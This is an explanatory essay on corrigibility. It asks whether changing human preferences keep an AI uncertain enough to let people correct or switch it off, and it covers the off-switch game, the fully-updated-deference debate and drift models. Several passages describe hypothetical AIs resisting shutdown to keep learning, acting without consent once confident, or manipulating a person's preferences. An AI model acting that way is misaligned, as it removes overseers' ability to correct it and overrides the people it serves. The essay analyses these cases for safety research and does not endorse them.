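# Changing and influenceable human preferences as a source of lasting uncertainty for AI

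## Why uncertainty about human preferences could make an AI accept correction

An AI system that pursues a goal usually has a reason to keep running, because it cannot reach the goal once someone switches it off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and several colleagues have proposed weakening that reason by leaving the system unsure what its goal is. The system would pursue whatever people want, start out not knowing exactly what that is, and treat a person's attempt to stop it as evidence of what they want. This would give it a reason for deference, which here means letting a person decide, correct the AI or switch it off when the AI could have acted on its own estimate.

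A well-known weakness of the proposal is that once the system has learned all it can about human preferences, correction gives it no new information. The argument from changing preferences is that if people's preferences keep changing, the AI may never finish learning and so may always have a reason to defer.

### Preferences, rewards and assistance games

In decision theory, a person's preferences rank outcomes and gambles between outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if those rankings meet a few consistency conditions, one can describe the person as having a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The person then chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its possible outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. One of the conditions is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee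 to water must prefer tea to water.

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error. Its designers supply a reward function that scores each step, and the machine looks for behaviour that earns the highest total score over time. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model of AI and considers it a mistake outside puzzles and board games. Designers can rarely write down everything people care about, and a capable machine with an incomplete objective has reason to resist anyone who tries to change that objective.

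Russell's replacement rests on three principles, which *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* states roughly as follows. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its information about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

The usual way for a machine to learn preferences from behaviour is Bayes' rule, which specifies how far to shift its probabilities when new evidence arrives. Suppose a household robot gives even odds to Ann preferring tea or coffee, and assumes that people pick the drink they prefer nine times in ten. After Ann picks coffee once, the odds that she prefers it are 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. After she picks it again, they are 81 to 1, or nearly 99%, and after five coffees in a row they are 59,049 to 1. If the robot takes Ann's taste to be fixed, it quickly becomes almost certain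 of what she prefers.

An assistance game models a human and a robot together. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give a recent formal version in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. At each step, the world is in some state *s*, the human takes an action *a*ᴴ, the robot observes it and takes an action *a*ᴿ, and the world moves to a new state. Both players receive the same reward, R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), where θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a prior, a set of probabilities over the possible values of θ, which it updates after each human action. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that maximises the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

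In an assistance game, the person and the robot share the same reward, so their interests don't conflict. The only difficulty is that they know different things. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who developed these games with Russell and others, explained how they differ from plain imitation in an interview with Filan (2021), host of the AI X-risk Research Podcast. A robot that copies someone's morning routine will wash its own face and then try to drink coffee, whereas a robot in an assistance game should have the coffee ready while the person is washing. The person also has a reason to act in ways that help the robot understand what they want.

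### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this model to a single decision. The robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan immediately, without consulting the human. It can switch itself off, which has a utility of zero. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and only the person knows which. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so a robot that could only act or shut down would act. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the person lets the plan go ahead in the good case and stops it in the bad case. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities.

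| Probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Switch itself off | Let the person decide | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The last column is the difference between deferring and the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human this gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. The gain is the smaller of the expected benefit of going ahead in the good cases and the expected harm avoided in the bad ones. At 0.7 these are 7 and 6, so the gain is 6. The result is related to a familiar theorem that free, truthful information cannot make a decision-maker worse off in expectation.

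It matters that the human's choice depends on what the plan is worth. If the person were replaced by a coin that switched the robot off half the time, waiting at 0.7 would be worth only 0.5, against 1 for acting, so the robot would have no reason to leave the switch alone. Russell similarly points out that uncertainty changes a machine's behaviour only if more evidence can come. If no evidence could ever settle what people want, the machine can average its candidate reward functions and pursue the result as if it were a known objective.

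People also make mistakes. Suppose Ann gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whether the plan is good or bad. If the robot's confidence in the plan is 0.7, deferring is still worth 5.7, far more than acting. At 0.99, deferring is worth 8.89 and acting at once is worth 9.7, so the robot goes ahead without her. Acting becomes the better choice once the robot's confidence passes about 95%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more refined model, in which errors are rarer when more is at stake, and find the same pattern: the robot defers only if it is uncertain or the human is nearly faultless. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the toddler to be able to switch the car off.

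Later work still finds that the robot's acceptance of correction depends on uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) rebuilds the game using actual machine-learning models, with a robot that learns from a person's stated choices. The robot always stays under supervision if the person is perfectly rational, but if the person's rationality is limited, it does so only when it explicitly represents its own uncertainty about what they value. A standard neural network doesn't meet this condition because it produces only a single best guess.

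Uncertainty also isn't enough to make an AI correctable if the person has no way to remove it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with an example in which a human and a robot are building one of two shapes from toy blocks, and the human wants shape A. The next block can go on the side or on top. Shape A requires it on the side, while shape B allows either. The robot assumes that the human acts as if alone, choosing at random between equally good moves. A block on the side is then twice as likely from someone who wants A as from someone who wants B, so it doubles the robot's odds on A. If the robot began with a probability of 0.3 on A, it ends at about 0.46 and completes B. A block on top would only have raised the probability of B. Whenever the robot starts with a probability above two-thirds on B, the human has no move that prevents it from building B, even though placing the block on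 the side leaves the robot uncertain.

As a remedy, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that interprets each move as one the human chose partly to inform it. In their example, the robot then identifies the shape from one move.

### Fully updated deference

In the table, the gain from deferring shrinks to zero as the robot becomes sure of the plan's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same when they represented the robot's belief about that value as a bell curve and let the curve narrow to a point. Learning narrows the curve, so it also weakens the incentive to defer. In his interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell described a version of the game with many rounds, in which the robot's uncertainty about the objective falls as play goes on.

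Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, has pressed this into an objection to the whole approach. It goes by the name of fully updated deference: an AI that has learned all it can about preferences has no further reason to defer. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), explains the objection and prints an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell. (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley.)

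The off-switch game gives the robot three options, but Yudkowsky argues that a capable AI would have a fourth, which is to prevent the shutdown, keep gathering evidence about what people want, and act once it has finished. Take the plan worth +10 or −20 again, and suppose that the AI could find out which by watching people for a while, and that it has a fallback plan worth 2 in case the main plan is bad. Letting the person decide is still worth 7, because in the bad case the person switches the AI off and the fallback never happens. Staying on, learning and then acting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, so the uncertainty that gave the AI a reason to ask now gives it a reason to stay on.

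This problem can arise even if the AI never becomes certain. According to Yudkowsky, the AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort of looking, and its remaining uncertainty then averages out in the way Russell describes. A sufficiently capable AI can also predict that it will reach this point, so it has a reason to protect itself from shutdown long before then.

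This is a problem if the AI has not learned what people want by then, and the blog post uses a deliberately absurd case to show how that could happen. In all of the AI's hypotheses, people want a universe full of paperclips, and it is unsure only about the colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks for their favourite colour, they answer red, and it makes red paperclips. The AI was uncertain and took account of what people told it, but this didn't help because the truth was not among its hypotheses.

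Russell replied that the example was circular. An AI could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given zero probability to everything else, and no sensible designer would do that. He also treated "stay on and keep observing" as an action like any other. The off-switch result therefore applies to it too, and the AI should ask first unless it is sure the human would allow it. For smaller errors, he argued that an AI whose estimate of human utility was off by 0.1% would still deliver at least 99.9% of what a perfect one could, which is probably far more than people would manage unaided.

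Yudkowsky did not accept that the errors would be small. He thought any learning rule we currently know how to state would, even after all the evidence is in, settle on something far from what people value. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needs to stop, but an AI whose rule is missing one line would not let anyone add it. The post concludes, reasonably, that the two disagree about whether an AI can end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

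Other defenders of the approach have made two further replies. One is that the limit may be a long way off, because human preferences are complicated and a careful learner with a great deal at stake could remain usefully uncertain for as long as people need to correct it. The other is that a machine that has learned preferences correctly needs no correction. Hadfield-Menell similarly told Filan that an off switch is arguably unnecessary if the designers set up the inference properly and the uncertainty has truly gone. But according to his own paper, a robot may know exactly what a person values and still lack some fact about the world that the person has, so it could choose a course the person can see is disastrous.

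Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has given what seems the best answer to these replies. If an AI has reason to defer only until it has enough evidence, someone must still specify a learning procedure that would reach the right answer given unlimited data. Many researchers think this is very hard, and they hoped for a correctable machine precisely so that they could fix the procedure if they got it wrong. Uncertainty about preferences gives them more time, which may be very valuable, but they still have to specify the procedure correctly.

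Some modelling evidence shows how learning can go wrong. In the many-round game, which Hadfield-Menell studied with Smitha Milli, the human sees ten possible actions in each round and names one, and the robot may follow or not. When the robot's model included every feature of the actions that mattered to the human, the robot did better by weighing the order against its own estimate than by always obeying. Irrelevant extra features did little harm, because the robot eventually ruled them out. But when relevant features were missing, the robot could become confidently wrong, and with enough of them missing it might disobey in the first round. So the danger that worries Yudkowsky does not require a prior as strange as the one about paperclips. It can arise when designers leave out something that people care about, which happens all the time.

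### The argument from changing preferences

All of this assumes that θ, the thing the robot is learning, is fixed. Filan raised the problem of fully updated deference with Hadfield-Menell, suggesting that at some point the system must have learned everything human behaviour can teach it. Hadfield-Menell answered that if preferences can drift, "that's not necessarily true."

This is the clearest statement of the idea by anyone who works on assistance games, but it is modest. He said that learning need not end, not that drift guarantees permanent deference, and he immediately added that it is quite unclear what researchers are assuming about such agents. Concluding from his remark that an AI will always have a reason to defer requires at least five premises.

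1. An AI defers while it is uncertain about people's preferences in ways that people can resolve.
2. People's preferences keep changing.
3. The AI cannot fully predict the changes.
4. People know their new preferences better than the AI does.
5. The AI does not control the changes.

The example of Ann and her coffee shows why each condition is needed. After five coffees, the robot is almost certain what Ann wants. If her taste can change, that estimate may be wrong this morning, so asking her is useful again. But if she switches to tea every June, a robot that has noticed the pattern can change the order on the first of the month without asking. If her taste shifts before she notices, and the robot can tell from how much she leaves in the cup, her answer is no better than the robot's estimate and may be worse. And if the robot does the shopping, it could buy only coffee until she stops thinking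 about tea, which would end the uncertainty without the robot ever deferring to her.

The premise about deference is a general form of the off-switch result and has the same limits. It gives an AI a limited reason to defer. At a probability of 0.99, the robot gained 0.2 by deferring, so a loss of more than 0.2 from pausing would have outweighed that gain.

Russell has written about several of the other premises without concluding from them that an AI would have a lasting reason to defer. *If We Succeed* discusses the "plasticity" of human preferences. They seem to change with experience, and they have to, since newborns lack the preferences of adults. Russell treats this mainly as a problem. It is unclear whether the machine should help the person of 2022, the same person in 2035, or some average over time. A machine might also gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to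 satisfy, much as propaganda does, which directly challenges the premise that the AI does not control the changes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* also lists plasticity among the open problems of his approach.

A recent model comes closer to the premises but again does not reach the conclusion. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, studies an assistance game that lasts for many rounds. The human's preference may be different in every round, and only the human sees it. The assistant sees what the human does, responds, and learns what reward the two of them earned. The paper gives learning methods for both players and compares their total reward with a benchmark of about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. The shortfall from that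 benchmark grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

So, in theory, an assistant can remain useful to someone whose preferences never settle. But the model has no off switch, so it can't show whether the assistant would let the human stop it. It also relies on the important assumption that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round, so nothing the assistant does can alter it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that when later preferences may depend on earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits on learning to assist well.

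Even the simplest premise, that preferences keep changing, depends on what θ represents. Hadfield-Menell offered Filan two readings. θ might represent something like a person's welfare in the moral philosopher's sense, which could stay the same for a lifetime, but its connection with the person's behaviour would be very complicated and they might not know it themselves. Or θ might represent how the person feels from day to day. Behaviour is then a fair guide to θ, but he called the assumption that θ never changes "just wrong" in this case.

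## What counts as a change in preferences

An AI mostly sees what people do and say, and that can change while what they ultimately want stays the same. So when people give up meat, go off their favourite bands or vote for parties they used to despise, that doesn't prove that their ultimate preferences have changed.

Suppose Ann has drunk coffee for years, and her new household robot has seen her choose it five mornings in a row. On the sixth morning she asks for tea. Any of five explanations could account for her request.

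| Explanation | Why Ann asks for tea | What the robot should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Change in what she ultimately wants | She used to enjoy the bitterness of coffee and no longer does | Tea, until her taste changes again |
| Change in belief | Her doctor tells her that coffee is raising her blood pressure | Coffee again if the doctor turns out to be wrong |
| Preference that always depended on circumstances | She has a cold, and has always wanted tea when she has a cold | Coffee once she recovers |
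| Inconsistent or careless answer | She is half asleep and presses the wrong button | Coffee tomorrow |
| Discovery of a preference held all along | A friend has just made her the first good tea she has ever tasted | Tea, with no particular reason to expect another change |

The robot described earlier assumes that Ann's taste is fixed, so it can explain the tea only as a slip. One tea lowers its odds that she prefers coffee from 59,049:1 to 6,561:1, and she would have to order tea on four more mornings to bring the odds back to even. A robot that allows for the other explanations can react sooner, but it then has to work out which of them is true.

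Expected utility can separate a change in Ann's beliefs from a change in what she wants. Suppose the taste of coffee is worth 10 to her, the taste of tea 7, and damage to her health −20. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that coffee harms her, coffee is worth 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9 and she drinks it. If the doctor raises that chance to 40%, coffee is worth 2 and she switches to tea, although none of the three values has changed. She would also switch if the chance had stayed at 5% but the taste of coffee had fallen to 5, because coffee would then be worth 4. The robot could find out which had happened by offering her decaffeinated coffee, which she may well accept if she is worried about caffeine but won't if she dislikes the taste.

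*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* adds changes in prior beliefs as an intermediate case. In its simplest model, preferences change only because people receive new information. The second model also lets their prior beliefs change, such as how much Ann trusted doctors to begin with. Only the third lets their fundamental desires change, and the argument from changing preferences depends most on this kind of change.

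The line between discovering a preference and acquiring one is harder to draw. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the example of durian, a pungent fruit that people tend to love or despise. Nobody can know what it is like, or how much they will value it, from other people's descriptions before tasting it. Someone who turns out to love durian preferred it all along if a preference is a disposition to enjoy something, but not if a preference has to be something that already guides their choices. For an AI, the practical difference is that discoveries can run out. Once Ann has tried every drink in the shop, she has nothing left to discover there, but her tastes could keep changing indefinitely.

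### Fixed tastes in new circumstances

Some economists have tried to explain behaviour without changes in taste. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, they look for an explanation in changes in incomes or in prices, which they define very broadly.

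In their model, people want things that they produce from market goods, time and skill, such as social distinction or the enjoyment of music. They value the market goods only as inputs. A household maximises U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Z is one of these products. U stays fixed, while the cost of producing each Z changes.

People who listen to more and more classical music are usually said to have acquired a taste for it. Stigler and Becker instead explain that listening builds skill, so the same hour yields more enjoyment. If a beginner needs an hour to get the enjoyment a practised listener gets in twenty minutes, practice has cut the time needed by two-thirds, and people tend to consume more of something when it takes less to get. Heroin has the opposite effect, because past use reduces the euphoria from each dose, so the same euphoria takes more heroin. If the user's demand for euphoria barely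 falls in response, they take more heroin and get less euphoria.

Stigler and Becker also explain advertising and fashion this way. An advertisement leads people to believe, rightly or wrongly, that a product gives them more of something they already wanted. Fashionable people want distinction, and last year's coat no longer provides it. On this view, Ann may have switched to tea because she has learned to tell good tea from bad and now gets more out of each cup.

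Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be directly proved, and they ask readers to judge it by whether it gives more useful explanations than its rival. That makes it more a research strategy than a finding about how people think. An economist who cannot find the price that changed can always assume that there was one. The heroin example also seems strained, because heroin acts on the brain, which produces desires, and it would be surprising if only the cost of euphoria changed.

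But the strategy matters for AI even if it is wrong about human psychology, because an AI could use it to predict people. We can write what Ann wants at time *t* as θₜ = *f*(*c*ₜ), where *c*ₜ is her circumstances and *f* is a rule that stays the same. Her wants may differ every day, so in one sense her preferences keep changing, but an AI could still finish learning *f*. After that it would be uncertain only about her circumstances, and it could often check those without asking her. For example, a robot that knows she wants tea when she has a cold could take her temperature instead of asking whether she wants tea.

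This would weaken the argument from changing preferences without refuting it. Some of the relevant circumstances are in Ann's head, such as how anxious she feels or what she was just thinking about, and she usually knows those better than the robot. The rule may also take a very long time to learn. Twenty circumstances that can each be present or absent make more than a million combinations, and Ann will live through few of them, so the robot would have to generalise to the rest. It could do that well, but it could also become confidently wrong if its model left out something that mattered to her, as happened in Hadfield-Menell and Milli's game with missing features.

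### Preferences that people construct when asked

Many psychologists doubt that people always have a preference before someone asks for it. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) thinks the research mostly supports the view that people form their preferences when asked.

His main evidence is a series of experiments that he began with Sarah Lichtenstein, including one on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players saw two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

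- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. When players chose between them, they picked each about equally often. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the one with the big prize. Even among the players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the other. Choosing between the bets and pricing them should produce the same ranking, but for most of the players who chose the safer bet, they did not.

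The economists David Grether and Charles Plott hoped to discredit the result, so they ran their own version with better incentives and controls for thirteen possible flaws, but they still found the reversals. A later analysis attributed only 10% of reversals to circular preferences and 90% to the difference between choosing and pricing. This is probably because a price is a sum of money, so people setting one start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

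In *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe people building preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. Simon and colleagues (2008) add that people often change their preferences while making a decision. Slovic has in mind choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. People probably don't construct their liking for coffee afresh each morning. Two experiments eliminated preference reversals by making people trade repeatedly, with feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

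Constructed preferences do not necessarily keep an AI uncertain about what people will choose, even though there is nothing fixed for it to learn. An AI that knew the casino experiments could predict the players' answer to each question fairly well. But it could not learn from the experiments which answer to act on, and asking a third time in a new way might only produce a third answer. The AI would also partly determine the answer by choosing the question, which is awkward for an argument that needs the AI not to control how preferences change.

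*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) takes a position between fixed tastes and preferences made up on the spot. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Someone choosing between two job offers might then change their preference in an afternoon while caring as much as ever about money, interesting work and being near their parents. An AI that learned only the preferences would have to start again each time they changed. One that learned the values might have less to relearn, but it would still have to predict how the person would weigh them, and the values may change too.

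### Unstable answers about who should get a kidney

The evidence so far has been about whether people give different answers to different questions. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people the same questions repeatedly over several days. They followed the design of *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), a study with fewer than 50 participants.

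Participants read about two hypothetical patients and decided who should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the number of children who depended on the patient, the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, drinking before diagnosis and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 of these comparisons and took about 22 minutes. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the features and the patients in a new order each time so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three sessions. All five sessions were completed by 132 people, who took a little over eight days on average.

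When people faced the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the considerations were more evenly balanced. They also changed their answers more if they considered more features, and somewhat more if they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues infer that the instability is not just random noise, because it varies with how people deliberate.

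That inference is weaker than it looks, because someone whose moral views never changed would also waver more on hard comparisons if they chose with some randomness. AI researchers often assume that people do choose this way, and that they make fewer errors when one option is much better. In the version that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, the probability of picking the worse of two options is 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)), where Δ is the difference in value between them and β measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 1, a person picks the worse option 12% of the time when the difference is 2 and 38% of the time when it is 0.5. The stability score also ignores order. A person who favoured patient A six times and then patient B four times gets the same score as someone who made those choices in a random order, although only the first appears to have changed their mind.

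To better detect real change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They then applied the models from different sessions to 10,000 new pairs of patients and measured how often the outputs agreed beyond chance. Agreement was lower for sessions that were further apart. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but it is better evidence of change than the repeated questions are, because purely random errors would not grow with time.

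They also divided people at the median on both measures. The resulting groups suggest that several things were going on at once:

- Answers and fitted models were both stable for 147 people, and another 49 had stable answers but shifting models. Both groups came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they thought, or they may have been getting tired.
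- For 55 people, the answers wavered but the models stayed much the same. This looks most like noise around a settled view.
- Both were unstable for 153 people. The weight they gave to each feature moved a great deal, but the measure adds up squared changes from one session to the next, so it grows whether the weights move steadily in one direction or bounce around. These people also answered faster than the 55, which suggests that they thought less about each case.

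Instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate neural network on each person's choices, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. They also trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, on everyone's answers together. Its gap was 5 points, but it did worse than the personal networks for every group. Either real change or noise could explain these gaps, since random mistakes are unpredictable.

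A more telling test was to train the network on one session and evaluate it on later ones. For people who were unstable on both measures, its error rate rose with the number of comparisons since training. The increase was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions and narrowly missed significance for the other. Random slips alone would have kept the error rate flat, but fatigue might also have raised it, as might people simplifying their decisions to get through the survey.

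The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that something changed in some people within about a week, but it cannot show how much of this was moral change. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone do not reveal why someone chose differently, and they recommend collecting people's reasons as well. Their data suggest that reasons will be of limited help, however. On one of three measures, the people with the steadiest answers described their decisions least accurately, apparently because they listed more features as important than they used.

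The distinction between slips and changes of view matters for the argument from changing preferences, because asking people repeatedly averages out slips but cannot determine a view that is still changing. But a few days of hypothetical decisions by members of the public are weak evidence of how much people's values change over ten years, and periods of that length matter more for an AI meant to remain correctable.

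### Choices that change the person who makes them

The best case for deep change in preferences may come from a few major life events, which the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, focuses on having a first child. Prospective parents are supposed to decide whether they want a child by imagining what it would be like. Paul argues that they cannot rationally decide this way, because they cannot know what having a child is like until they have one.

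Paul compares childless people to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour, but she learns what red looks like only when she leaves. Before then, she cannot say whether she will find it delightful or frightening. Paul argues that childless people likewise cannot put even an approximate value on having a child, so they cannot calculate its expected utility. Parenthood may also replace some of their core preferences with very different ones, whereas trying durian only teaches people what they like.

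The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies to Paul. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who helped raise a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul answers that such a person may already have had the transformative experience. Amy Kind thinks the difficulty is a matter of degree, and that someone with a good enough imagination could work up from babysitting to imagining parenthood. *Expecting the Unexpected* objects that the novelty of the experience plays no special role in Paul's argument, and that what remains of her challenge comes from problems decision theorists already knew about. That objection concerns whether the choice can be rational, so even if it is right, people could still be bad at foreseeing what they will want afterwards.

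An AI could have records of a great many parents, which no prospective parent has, but Sarah Moss's defence of Paul shows why these might not be enough to predict what parenthood will be like for a particular person. Suppose that half of all people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who does not know which group she will be in cannot take 50% as her own chance. An AI might sort people into groups far better than she could, but it would face the same problem with any relevant trait it had not identified.

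Another weakness of reports from people who have been through the change is that they reflect the preferences those people have afterwards. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) imagines an offer to become a vampire. All the vampires recommend it enthusiastically, but they are judging by the preferences of vampires. Similarly, an AI that counted satisfied parents would learn how people feel about parenthood once it has changed them, which may not tell it what a childless person wants now.

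Parenthood therefore fits the argument from changing preferences better than coffee or kidneys do. A person's preferences may change deeply, in ways that neither they nor the AI can fully predict, and afterwards the parent knows something that the AI may have to ask about. Before the birth, though, the parent-to-be has no such advantage, and the AI may well predict the change better. Most people also go through only a few changes this large, so an AI that served one person could be uncertain for a year after each of them and nearly certain for the decades in between.

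## Whether drifting preferences keep an AI uncertain

The third premise of the argument from changing preferences is that the AI cannot fully predict how people's preferences will change. The AI stays uncertain only if preferences keep changing faster than it can learn about the changes, and simple mathematical models show when that happens.

### Preferences that take small random steps

Suppose Ann's preference for tea over coffee is a number θ, which is positive when she prefers tea. Every night θ moves up or down by a random step with variance *q*, the average squared size of the steps. Every morning Ann rates tea against coffee for her robot, and the rating equals θ plus a random error with variance *r*. Let *q* be 0.01 and *r* be 1, so that a typical step is about 0.1 and a typical error is about 1.

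Let P be the robot's uncertainty just before a rating, measured as the variance of its belief about θ. If beliefs and errors both follow bell curves, the rating reduces this uncertainty to P*r*/(P + *r*). Ann's taste then takes another step overnight, which adds *q*. In the long run the two effects balance, and the uncertainty is back at P by the next morning:

P = P*r*/(P + *r*) + *q*

Multiplying both sides by P + *r* and cancelling leaves P² = *q*P + *qr*. The positive solution of this quadratic equation is

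P = (*q* + √(*q*² + 4*qr*)) / 2

With the numbers above, P settles at about 0.105 before each rating and 0.095 after it, with each rating removing the 0.01 of variance that drift adds overnight. A robot that starts with a variance of 1 gets down to 0.12 after ten ratings and 0.098 after twenty, but never below 0.095. Its estimate of θ will typically be off by about 0.3, however long it has known Ann.

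If *q* is zero, so that Ann's taste never changes, nothing puts the variance back. After *n* ratings it is about *r*/*n*, which is 0.001 after 1,000 ratings and keeps shrinking towards zero. This is the situation behind the problem of fully updated deference. In the random-step model, by contrast, the robot never finishes learning, as Hadfield-Menell suggested to Filan. (How much reason a variance of 0.1 gives the robot to defer is a separate matter, because that depends on what it has to decide.)

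The robot may not know *q* at the start and can take a long time to learn it. The difference between ratings on consecutive days has a variance of *q* + 2*r* = 2.01, almost all of it from rating error. For ratings 1,000 days apart, the variance is 1,000*q* + 2*r* = 12, which makes the drift obvious. The kidney experiments lasted little more than a week for most people, so they provide almost no basis for estimating *q* for moral views.

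### What lowers the floor

The table gives the long-run uncertainty for other values of *q* and *r*. The last column gives P/(P + *r*), the share of each surprise that the robot accepts. A surprise is the gap between Ann's rating and what the robot expected.

| Step variance *q* | Error variance *r* | Uncertainty before a rating | Uncertainty after a rating | Share of surprise accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
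| 0.01 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 9.5% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0001 | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.00105 | 0.00095 | 9.5% |
| 0 | 1 | shrinks to 0 | shrinks to 0 | shrinks to 0 |

Only the part of a change that the robot fails to predict counts towards *q*. If Ann's liking for tea rises by exactly 0.01 every day, the robot can add 0.01 to its estimate every night and be no less certain. If it doesn't know the rate, it can learn it. So *q* depends on the AI as well as the person, and is smaller for an AI that predicts better. But when *q* is small compared with *r*, P is roughly √(*qr*), so the floor on uncertainty falls more slowly than *q*. If an AI learned to predict 99% of the variance in Ann's steps, *q* would fall from 0.01 to 0.0001, but its uncertainty would fall only from about 0.1 to 0.01.

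Better observation also lowers the floor on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot can observe Ann's taste almost perfectly, the only thing it doesn't know each morning is what changed overnight, so P falls to about *q*. After the rating, it knows her current taste nearly exactly. This case (the third row of the table) should worry anyone who relies on the argument from changing preferences, because AI systems will probably get better at inferring what people want from their behaviour.

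However, clear observation helps only with the things an AI observes. In bandit problems, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards and learns only about the option it chose. In *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, Zhang (2026) proves bounds for the case in which the rewards can change. Less noise makes the rewards easier to estimate, but the decision-maker still has to keep checking options that may have improved since it last tried them.

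The same applies to Ann if there are 100 drinks she could have. Suppose that her liking for each one drifts separately with *q* = 0.01, and that the robot can ask about one drink a day and always gets a perfect answer. It asks about each drink once every 100 days, by which time the uncertainty about that drink has grown to 100 × 0.01 = 1. That is nearly ten times the floor for the single preference with noisy ratings. People care about far more than 100 things, so the number of preferences may be a stronger reason for lasting uncertainty than any feature of a single preference. The effect will be smaller in practice, because many preferences change together and a household robot can learn a lot without asking.

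The random-step model also favors the argument by letting Ann's taste drift without limit. Many tastes probably vary around a usual level instead. If θ moves a tenth of the way back to a known usual level each night before taking its random step, the uncertainty before each rating settles at about 0.045. Even if the robot never asked again, the uncertainty would rise only to 0.053. The robot would never know exactly how Ann felt on a given morning, but it would learn little from her noisy ratings that it couldn't have guessed.

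Preferences can also change less with age. Suppose that the variance of Ann's steps is 0.01 divided by the number of days the robot has known her. After 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the robot's uncertainty would be around 0.001 and still falling. In this model Ann never stops changing, and her steps would eventually carry her any distance from where she began, but they shrink quickly enough for the robot to track her preferences more and more closely. The argument therefore requires that preferences keep changing unpredictably and that the changes stay large.

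### Rare, sudden changes

Ann might instead keep the same taste for years and then switch overnight. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) works out how an ideal observer should track a source that switches between two states with a fixed probability H in each period.

If the robot's probability that Ann prefers coffee is *p* after today's answer, then before tomorrow's answer it should be

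*p*(1 − H) + (1 − *p*)H

because she may have preferred coffee and not switched, or preferred tea and switched. Even if *p* is almost 1, this is at most 1 − H. With H = 1/1,000, the robot can never start the day with odds of more than 999 to 1 on coffee.

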